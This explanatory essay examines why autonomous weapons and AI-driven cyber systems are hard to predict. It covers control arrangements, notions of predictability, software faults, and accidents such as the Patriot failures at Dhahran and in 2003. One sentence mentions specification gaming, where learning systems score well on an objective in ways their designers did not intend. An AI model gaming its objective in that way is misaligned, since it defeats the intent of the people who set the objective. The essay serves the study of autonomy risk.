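# Why autonomous weapons and cyber systems are hard to predict

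## What it means for an autonomous system to be unpredictable

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. An autonomous cyber system is software that, once released, chooses and carries out actions on computers or networks without a person approving each one. Armed forces want such systems mainly because they are fast and can work where jamming or distance cuts the link to a human operator. An early example is Israel's Harpy, a munition from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a more recent one, the Russian V2U of February 2025, a munition that can reportedly use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, select and attack targets without an operator.

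Whoever hands a task to an autonomous system can no longer know each choice in advance. The designers of a self-driving car cannot list every moment at which it must stop or turn, so they give it software that works this out from the traffic it meets. Control then has to rest on more general abilities. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, identified two. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave in its working environment, including the conditions under which it will fail, and so keep it out of those conditions. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it departs from what they intended. Each ability can partly make up for a lack of the other, so an operator who can halt a machine within a second needs to know less about it than one who has lost radio contact.

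### Autonomous weapons, cyber systems and AI agents

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same terms as above. Once activated, the weapon can select and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator", according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

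The two can be hard to tell apart. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. It is unclear whether the individual tanks that the drones then find are still the targets that a person chose.

Official definitions are less developed for autonomous cyber systems than for autonomous weapons. The US directive required new autonomous weapons to pass a demanding review by senior officials but exempted cyber weapons, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the directive was revised in 2023. The newest kind of autonomous cyber system is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools that it uses over many steps to pursue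 a task. A language model on its own only produces text, but once its operator connects it to a command line and lets its commands run without approval, that text affects real machines.

In these definitions, "chooses" is shorthand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that machines cannot properly be said to decide, choose or act at all. The question of foresight does not depend on settling this, because it arises whenever the target or command comes from a computation that no person checked.

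In many recent systems, that computation uses a neural network. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image, and outputs numbers, such as a score for each type of vehicle. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (for example, replacing negative values with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. In symbols, a layer computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* and *b* hold the learned numbers, and *f* is the simple rule. Large networks contain billions of learned numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the outputs fit a body of examples.

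### Three forms of human control

How much an operator needs to foresee depends on what the operator can still do after launch. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, or "human in the loop", the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. In supervised operation, or "human on the loop", it continues unless a person stops it. In fully autonomous operation, or "human out of the loop", nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time, and people learn how it behaved only afterwards.

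These describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. A household thermostat runs fully autonomously while its owner is out, but if the owner can adjust it from a phone, it is supervised for as long as the owner is watching. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop because they can fly a whole mission by themselves. Yet a person still makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security.

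A person can also supervise a system without having real control over it. When a self-driving car is moving through dense traffic at motorway speed, a steering wheel is of little use to a passenger who is not paying attention. Scharre calls this "the illusion of control". The same wheel is a real safeguard in a slow vehicle with an attentive driver. Where a person cannot react in time, safety depends entirely on predicting what the system will do, and the system can do more harm before anyone stops it.

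### Unpredictable to whom, and in which conditions

Delegates and officials have long argued over whether autonomous weapons are predictable without agreeing on what the word means. *Mystery Machines* (2020), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), described "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an intelligent system to be predictable. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) defined a predictable weapon as one that, within the task limits of its design, behaves as people anticipated and produces the result they intended. Wallach added that nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable, so predictability comes in degrees, which can in theory be expressed as a probability. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define the term more broadly, as the degree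 to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect.

The wider sense of unpredictability suits weapons better, because an operator can fail to foresee what a weapon will do even when it works as designed. For example, an armed drone on patrol during a crisis might correctly identify an enemy radar, attack it as its designers specified, and start a war its operator never intended.

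A system is unpredictable when a given person, with given information, cannot foresee what it will do or cause in given conditions. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates how the predictability of a perception error depends on what soldiers know beforehand. If tests have shown that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error in battle. If an infrared sensor reads the heat of several clustered radiators as people, and no test ever produced that error, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it varies with the environment and with how well the people involved can understand the system.

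Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, published in January 2026, put this dependence into a formula. They write *V* for the outcome that someone cares about, such as whether a car arrives safely, and *v* for the value it actually takes. The unpredictability of the outcome is

Q = min over *p̂* in *F* of E[ *S*( *p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v* ) ]

Here *i* is the particular task, *s* the system and *u* the user. The forecasting method *p̂* predicts the outcome from those three, and the penalty *S* grows as the forecast departs from what happens. E is the average over all the cases that may arise. *F* is the set of forecasting methods that a person can build and run. Q is therefore the average penalty when that person forecasts as well as they can. A person with better methods has a larger *F*, so the same machine may be less unpredictable for them.

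Their main illustration is a set of six self-driving cars that have the same average success rate, 62.5 per cent, but differ in how predictable their failures are. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell from a map which journeys to avoid. Another's depend on fog. Predicting the failures of two more requires knowing about both the road and the fog, and the failures of the last two follow no simple pattern in either.

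Predicting every turn of the wheel would be impossible and would defeat the purpose of an automatic driver. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), makes a related distinction between technical and operational predictability. Technical predictability is about whether a system performs its task as well in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is about how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions in an actual operation. A surveillance drone might recognise armoured vehicles as accurately in the field as it did on the test range, and so be technically predictable, while its operator has no idea which valley it will search next or what it will find there. Good test results are evidence of technical predictability but much weaker evidence of operational predictability, which also depends on the terrain,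 the enemy and the people who happen to be present.

### Randomness, unreliability and opacity

An autonomous system can be unpredictable without being random. Zhou and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from irreducible chance from uncertainty that comes from missing information or weak forecasting methods, which better testing or better models can reduce. A program with no element of chance always gives the same output for the same input, yet it will surprise a person who does not know which inputs it will receive or who cannot work through its millions of lines of code. Much of the unpredictability of autonomous systems is of this reducible kind, so it makes sense to ask how far anyone can reduce it.

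Unpredictability also differs from unreliability. Suppose a program sorts consumer complaints into five departments. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a program that always picks the right department and one that always picks a wrong one are equally easy to forecast, although only the first is useful. They also consider a program that picks at random, and so is right one time in five, and put its predictability at 20 per cent. By their own definition the figure should be 80 per cent, since a forecaster who expects an error every time will be right four times in five. The corrected figure strengthens their point that a very unreliable program can be quite predictable. Engineers have traditionally judged weapons by their reliability, and Wallach argues that a separate term became necessary only when that standard no longer sufficed for increasingly autonomous computers and robots. One can be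 sure that such a system will fail without knowing how. Holland Michel described this difficulty when UNIDIR released a later report on data problems in military systems, calling the ways in which autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Opacity, the inability to tell from a system's internals why it gave an output, makes prediction harder, but an opaque system can still be predictable. Explanation usually comes after an event, whereas prediction must come before it. A passenger who knows that a car fails in fog can predict its failures without understanding its software. Opacity is also distinct from autonomy. When an opaque program labels objects in photographs for a human analyst, the analyst may notice a wrong label. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* considers such a program inside a weapon that engages whatever it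 labels a threat, where a wrong label can lead to a mistaken attack that nobody foresaw and perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

### A landmine, an inaccurate gun and a radar-seeking munition

A landmine is one of the simplest weapons: it explodes when the pressure on it passes a threshold. A technician can state in advance how it will respond to any load, because the mechanism is neither opaque nor random. But the soldier who buries it cannot say who will step on it, or whether that will happen tomorrow or in twenty years. Controlling the place, with a fence or a guard for example, would reduce that uncertainty in a way that further study of the mine would not.

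If a gun misses 10 per cent of the time, purely by chance, nobody can foresee whether the next shot will hit. The best available forecast is a 90 per cent chance of a hit. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality, penalises a forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome, counting a hit as 1 and a miss as 0. Here the average penalty is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09. A perfect forecaster would score zero, but no forecaster can do better than 0.09 with this gun, because the remaining uncertainty is all chance. A commander can still plan for a thousand shots, because the expected number of misses is 100 and about 95 per cent of such series will have between 81 and 119.

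The calculation assumes that one miss does not make the next more likely. If the misses came from a software fault triggered by fog, every gun of that type might miss all day on a foggy day, and a 10 per cent rate measured in mixed weather would be a poor guide to their accuracy that day.

As with a landmine, the Harpy's operators know the rule it follows but not which target it will strike. Scharre compares it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so a crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The crew can consider whether that radar is in a town and who lives next to it. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over thirty times as long, so its operators need to know only roughly where radars may be. They can judge the general risk of attacking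 radars in that area, but they cannot consider the surroundings of the particular radar it will strike, and they may be unable to recall it if they learn something new.

Even if both weapons carried the same seeker and targeting software, the Harpy's operators could foresee less, because its targeting rule operates over more time and space. An operator can restrict both. The Harpy does have one firm limit. It destroys itself in its first attack, so it can strike at most one wrong target.

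### Where predictable behaviour stops

Scharre warns against calling complex autonomous systems unpredictable without qualification, because they may behave predictably and safely under most operating conditions. However, nobody can confidently verify their behaviour under all conditions, and as systems grow more complex, operators become less certain under which conditions failures begin. Wallach, who argued for a broad prohibition on autonomous weapons, likewise wrote that complex adaptive systems act unpredictably "on occasion".

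Operators need to be able to identify those occasions beforehand. If they know that a system fails in fog, they can keep it on the ground in fog, but a thousand successes in clear weather would not warn them of the problem. Five causes keep people from discovering in time the conditions in which a system fails: hardware, code and specifications have faults; interactions between parts multiply the possible behaviours; the system meets conditions that nobody tested; nobody can read a trained neural network as they would read a program; and code that has spread over many computers acts where nobody is watching.

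## Malfunction in hardware, code and specification

A malfunction is a failure caused by a fault in a system's own hardware, code or specification (the statement of what the system is supposed to do). It is the most familiar of the five causes and in principle the most fixable, since engineers can usually repair a fault once they find it. But a fault can exist for years without any visible effect.

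### Fault, error and failure

Engineers give "failure", "error" and "fault" different meanings. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, such as an incorrect number in memory. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a wrong sign in a line of code.

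Suppose a drone's landing software has a wrong sign in its correction for crosswinds. As long as the drone lands in still air, the computer never uses the correction and the fault is dormant. In a crosswind the fault becomes active, and the computer calculates the wrong steering angle, which is an error. If a second program catches the error, an observer will notice nothing. Otherwise the drone veers off the runway, which is a failure.

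A test therefore reveals a fault only if the testers create the condition that activates it and the resulting error shows in the system's behaviour. Even then, they may not be able to repeat the result. Laprie calls a fault "solid" if engineers can activate it again at will and "elusive" if they cannot reliably reproduce it.

*On Dependability Concepts* (2004) explains that the failure of a component can be a fault in the larger system around it. If the drone's altimeter fails, its navigation computer has to handle a fault. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents...* (2016) points out that a failed system may also keep running but behave very differently, and its operator may not realise that anything is wrong.

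### Where faults come from

Hardware faults often come from wear or chance, as when a solder joint cracks or a stray particle flips a bit in a memory chip. Such faults mostly affect one machine at a time, so engineers can measure how often they occur and add spares. Suppose a flight computer has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down during a mission. If three of them vote on every output, the vote can go wrong only if two break down in the same mission. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million.

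This calculation assumes that the breakdowns are independent. Coding faults, places where the program departs from its specification, are not independent, because every copy of the program contains the same ones. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the first day. Three computers that run the same program on the same inputs will reach the same wrong answer, so a vote among them will not detect the error.

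A specification fault occurs when a program correctly follows a wrong instruction. In June 2025, support vessels were towing uncrewed boats out of a Californian harbour for a Pentagon test when one switched into autonomous mode. In that mode, its software required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, evidently with no exception for a vessel towing it. The boat sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Another crew rescued the captain within three minutes.

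An operator on the dock set this off by mistakenly sending a command that released the boat's safety lock, according to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled...* (2026). The 80-metre rule had been harmless under tow only because the lock kept it inactive. The rule explains why the boat moved away, but it remains unclear why the boat later turned back towards the towboat at speed.

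Investigators can miss a specification fault if they ask only whether the software met its requirements. Ding's *Machine Failing* describes the USS *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's report blamed the crew and held that the software had performed flawlessly, but later investigators pointed to problems with the navigation software. Systems that learn from a stated objective can also score well on it in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming.

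### How many defects remain in a large program

Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code for some programs that have gone through rigorous testing. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so the number of remaining defects would be between

20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 and 20,000 × 0.5 = 10,000.

Scharre took these rates, which are old, from *Code Complete*, a programming handbook by Steve McConnell. The 0.5 figure describes Microsoft's released products in about 1992, and the 0.1 figure comes from "cleanroom" development, a painstaking method from the 1980s. Scharre also gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, apparently from an early edition of the handbook. *Defects Density*, by yegor256, quotes a range of 1 to 25 from the 2004 edition. At that rate, 20 million lines would contain between 20,000 and 500,000 defects.

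In 2006, the software company Coverity scanned 17.5 million lines of open-source code and found an average of 0.434 defects per thousand lines across 32 projects. That falls within the range for rigorously tested code, but an automatic scanner finds only the kinds of defect it is designed to detect.

All such counts depend on how hard people have looked, so a program that nobody tests or uses has no known defects. The total also does not show how many defects are dangerous, and many may do nothing worse than misplace a label on a screen. The estimate gives only an order of magnitude, but that is enough to make zero an unreasonable assumption for a program of this size. According to Scharre, NASA did eliminate the errors in the Space Shuttle's code, but this required teams of engineers to laboriously check about 500,000 lines, a fortieth of the F-35's total. Scharre considers the process unfeasible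 for programs with millions of lines.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was protecting the air base there but did not engage the Scud. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) traced this failure to the way the battery's computer handled time (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

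When a Patriot's radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next and looks only at that region of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time of the last radar detection.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary expansion, 0.000110011001100..., never ends. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had only 24 bits, so they cut the expansion short. *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university web page, works out the missing part as about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, which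 gives a total error of

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as about 1,676 metres per second, so the missile covers roughly 575 metres in that time. GAO's table lists a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of 2,000 metres per second. Both shifts are far more than the 137 metres at which, according to the same table, the Patriot loses its target.

The computer's slightly short value for one tenth explains only part of the failure. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the computer converts both clock readings in the same slightly inaccurate way, the errors almost cancel when it subtracts one from the other. Skeel learned that programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine while adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles. About half a dozen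 places in the program needed the new routine, and the programmers missed some of them. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so a previously harmless approximation in code some twenty years old left the full error of a third of a second in the result.

The Patriot was also being used in a way its designers had not planned for. They expected it to spend a few hours at a site and to track aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. After five hours, the mismatched times would have shifted the range gate by only about 12 metres for a target at that speed.

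### Unpredictable or only unpredicted

The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after eight hours of continuous running. The system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, a Patriot would reach that point after about 20 hours. Army officials did not work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

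The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero.

A working battery might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Theodore Postol, a professor of science, technology and national security policy, concluded that Patriots destroyed no Scud warheads in the war, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992).

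Ding argues that Dhahran was not a "normal accident", an accident made unavoidable by a system's complexity, because specialists understood the cause and had already written a fix. Ding blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. Ding's argument seems right for the project office, which could have predicted the failure with one line of arithmetic. The crew at Dhahran had only a vague warning. Before the Israeli data arrived, even the engineers could have predicted the failure only if they had thought to ask what happens after 100 hours. American commanders had declined to use their own data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

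The failure could therefore have been predicted, although nobody did so. The same may be true of most dormant faults in a large program, since an engineer who finds a fault can usually calculate what it will do. But a commander deciding whether to launch a weapon needs to know about the faults nobody has found.

### One fault in a thousand weapons

In a common-mode failure, the same fault appears in every copy of a system under the same conditions. The US Navy experienced one in May 2025 while trying to launch 30 drone boats. Boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril, rejected their inputs and idled. Personnel were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that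 more than a dozen boats idled.

Stopping is often the safest way for a machine to fail, but the drifting boats were still a potential hazard to other vessels. Reuters reported that in another Navy test two months later, a drone boat stalled and a second one crashed into it while officials were trying to fix a software glitch.

A fault that makes weapons attack the wrong targets is much worse. Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing system can do before a person can stop or correct it. It depends on the hazard of the task, the speed of attacks, the ammunition on board, the weapon's reach and the time to correction. A rough formula is

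D = h × min(r × t, M)

where *h* is the harm from one wrong attack, *r* the number of wrong attacks per hour, *t* the hours until someone intervenes and *M* the number of munitions. Reach affects *r*, because a weapon that covers more ground comes across more targets. An autonomous cyber system has no magazine to empty, so *M* sets no limit on it.

Suppose a weapon carries four missiles and makes six wrong attacks an hour when it fails. It will fire all four if its operators need an hour to stop it, but only one if they need ten minutes. If they need an hour and each weapon has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, the outcome for a thousand copies depends on whether they fail independently or through a shared fault that the same conditions activate in all of them.

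| | Average wrong attacks per day | Chance that any weapon fails on a given day | Wrong attacks on a very bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weapon | 0.004 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 1,000 copies, independent failures | 4 | 63% | Fewer than 40, except on about one day in nine million |
| 1,000 copies, one shared fault | 4 | 0.1% | 4,000 |

Tests on a single weapon would give the same failure rate in both cases, so a commander could not tell from them which kind of fleet the weapon belonged to. Real fleets fall between the two extremes, because their weapons operate in different conditions and may run different software versions.

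### Ordinary weapons malfunction too

Shells fail to explode, missiles go astray, and a bad batch of fuzes can affect thousands of rounds. Scharre accepts that all weapons can fail, and that autonomous ones might even fail less often than human-controlled ones. The argument for treating autonomous weapons differently concerns what happens after a failure begins.

Scharre imagines two radar-hunting drones with the same faulty targeting software. One drone sends its operator an image of each target and waits for approval, so the operator can refuse a wrong target or, after one bad strike, stop further attacks. The other attacks without waiting for approval and may keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

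Thousands of people across a battlefield are also extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, Scharre writes. Their differences offer less protection when they all rely on the same faulty display. Even then, people on the spot may be able to limit the harm. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that after Patriot systems shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, their operators could physically disable the systems.

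The objection does show that some autonomous weapons are less dangerous than some ordinary ones. A faulty Harpy can strike only once, so it can do less harm than a bomber crew with the wrong coordinates that drops a full load of bombs on a town.

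## Why systems with many interacting parts are harder to foresee

A system can fail even when none of its parts breaks. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999, and investigators concluded that the most likely cause was an interaction between two parts that each worked. When the lander unfolded its legs, the jolt could produce a brief signal in the sensors that detect touchdown. The software would then have stored that signal and, about 40 metres above the ground, shut down the engines as if the craft had landed. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the programmers' written requirements did not mention them.

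To find this problem, engineers would have had to test the legs and the software together. The number of such combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

### When the number of combinations matters

A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. The number of possible states grows even faster. A system with 300 on/off settings has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states. A computer that had checked a billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

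A system can have a large number of states and still be predictable. If 300 switches each control one lamp, they also have 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, yet anyone can say which lamps will be lit. A cylinder of gas contains trillions of trillions of molecules, but an engineer can calculate the gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount. In both cases most states behave alike, and a short rule covers them all.

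A system is hard to predict when no such rule exists. Suppose the 300 settings fall into 30 groups of ten, and each setting affects only others in its own group. Engineers can then test each group separately, which takes 30 × 2¹⁰ = 30,720 tests. But if all 30 groups share a battery whose voltage drops when certain groups run at once, separate tests are no longer enough, even though the number of settings is the same. Engineers then have to find which combinations across the groups cause trouble, or redesign the power supply so that none can.

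### How a system without chance can defy prediction

A deterministic system, one without any element of chance, can defy prediction for three separate reasons: sensitivity to small differences, undecidability and plain size.

Sensitivity means that a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one later. In 1961 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run, typing in 0.506 where the machine had used 0.506127. The simulated weather soon bore no resemblance to that of the first run. In such systems an initial error δ₀ grows roughly as

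δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where *t* is the time and λ the rate of growth. If an error in an object's position doubles every second, one millimetre becomes about a metre in ten seconds. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely gains only another ten seconds of useful forecast.

Engineers design autopilots and steering systems to damp small errors, so most of a weapon's machinery does not amplify them. But software often contains thresholds, where a small difference in input can change the result completely. If a program labels anything that descends more steeply than a set angle as a missile, a difference of a tenth of a degree can decide whether an aircraft counts as a target.

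Undecidability limits what general methods for checking programs can do. In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever sending a command to fire. This holds for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The reasoning rests on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program would ever send the fire command. Someone could take a program that has nothing to do with weapons and add a final line that sends the command. The new program would send it only if the original program stopped, so the checker could also be used to determine whether the original stops, which Turing proved is impossible to do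 for every program.

Rice's theorem does not rule out checking any particular program. For example, a program that only prints a greeting will clearly never fire a missile. The theorem also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and programmers can make that answer rare by writing in a restricted style. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A weapon's computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle work through all of its states.

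In practice, real systems are too large for this. Three hundred on-off settings fit into less than 40 bytes of memory, and a weapon's computer has billions of bytes. For real weapons, size is usually a more serious obstacle than undecidability, but engineers can reduce it by keeping groups of parts separate.

### Normal accidents

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought the valve was shut because a light in the control room had gone out, but this meant only that the plant had sent the signal to shut it. Other instruments suggested that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply.

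Perrow attributed such accidents to interactive complexity combined with tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. It is tightly coupled if the links between its parts are so fast or rigid that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely stops a laboratory's work. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

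Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Better management offers only partial protection because it has to meet conflicting needs. *Machine Failing* explains that trouble that spreads quickly requires central authority, while trouble that is hard to understand requires decisions by people on the spot who know the system. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

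The theory is hard to test because it has no agreed measure of complexity and no estimate of how often accidents should occur. A defender can therefore always attribute a good safety record to luck.

Other researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous technologies with few accidents. Their examples of these "high-reliability organisations" include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. These organisations treat small errors as warnings and defer to experienced staff. They address Perrow's dilemma by letting authority move between the centre and the front line as the situation demands.

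It is uncertain how far an army can copy them. Hawley wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the US Army's Patriot air defence units had not met this standard in 2003 and still did not. He was an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. A carrier's crew can practise landings every day, while an air defence crew may wait months for its first real missile.

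Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), criticised both schools for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. The Mars lander's software met its written requirements and probably destroyed the craft by doing so. Leveson treats accidents as failures of control and asks which rule the design should have enforced and why it did not. In the lander's case, the rule was that the engines must run until touchdown. On this view, complexity does not make accidents inevitable, because designers can remove dangerous interactions. Leveson and colleagues pointed out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it spreads.

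In *Machine Failing*, Ding traces military software accidents further back, to how the software is bought. The US military has typically used the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors write the program, and soldiers try it only near the end. Ding argues that this produces confusing displays and leaves weaknesses undiscovered. By the time soldiers report a danger, changing the design is too expensive.

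One of Ding's cases can be read either way. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. By one reconstruction, the computer had automatically reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away, so when the crew asked about the old number, they received data on the wrong aircraft.

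This sounds like one of Perrow's unforeseeable interactions, but Ding replies that a system that renumbers tracks by itself should at least alert its operators. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s, had also pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy fielded the system without one, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper during combat.

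Ding's evidence is three accidents and one success, the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with its users. The cases show that some interactions seemed unforeseeable only because nobody had listened to the people who foresaw them. Four chosen cases are not enough to estimate how much the waterfall method raises the rate of accidents.

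### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the incidents generally involved "a complex chain of events and failures". The Patriots' main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot fire units.

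In 41,000 friendly sorties, American Patriots mistakenly engaged two aircraft. That is only about one in 20,000 flights, but 18 per cent of the Patriots' 11 engagements. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very small chance of misidentifying an aircraft could make a large share of launches wrong.

In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, because the lower sky is full of ambiguous objects. But ballistic missiles left too little time for semi-automatic mode, and after the Gulf War of 1991 the Army came to trust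 the automatic one.

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when it began to descend and its flight path matched the description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The description was very broad because it covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

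An electronic identification system should have corrected the mistake. The battery sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which may be why the battery had trouble obtaining the codes. The missing equipment also left the crew with poor information about other aircraft nearby.

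The crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time available as less than ten seconds, and neither account explains the difference. The American and British inquiries also differed in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), while the British board listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. The British list seems the better explanation, because a reply to the simpler code, a narrower description of enemy missiles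 or a few more seconds might each have saved the aircraft.

A person approved this launch, but that did little to restore control because the crew's judgement depended on a label from the same computer they were supposed to check. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained operators were also monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their unit had hit a real Iraqi missile the day before.

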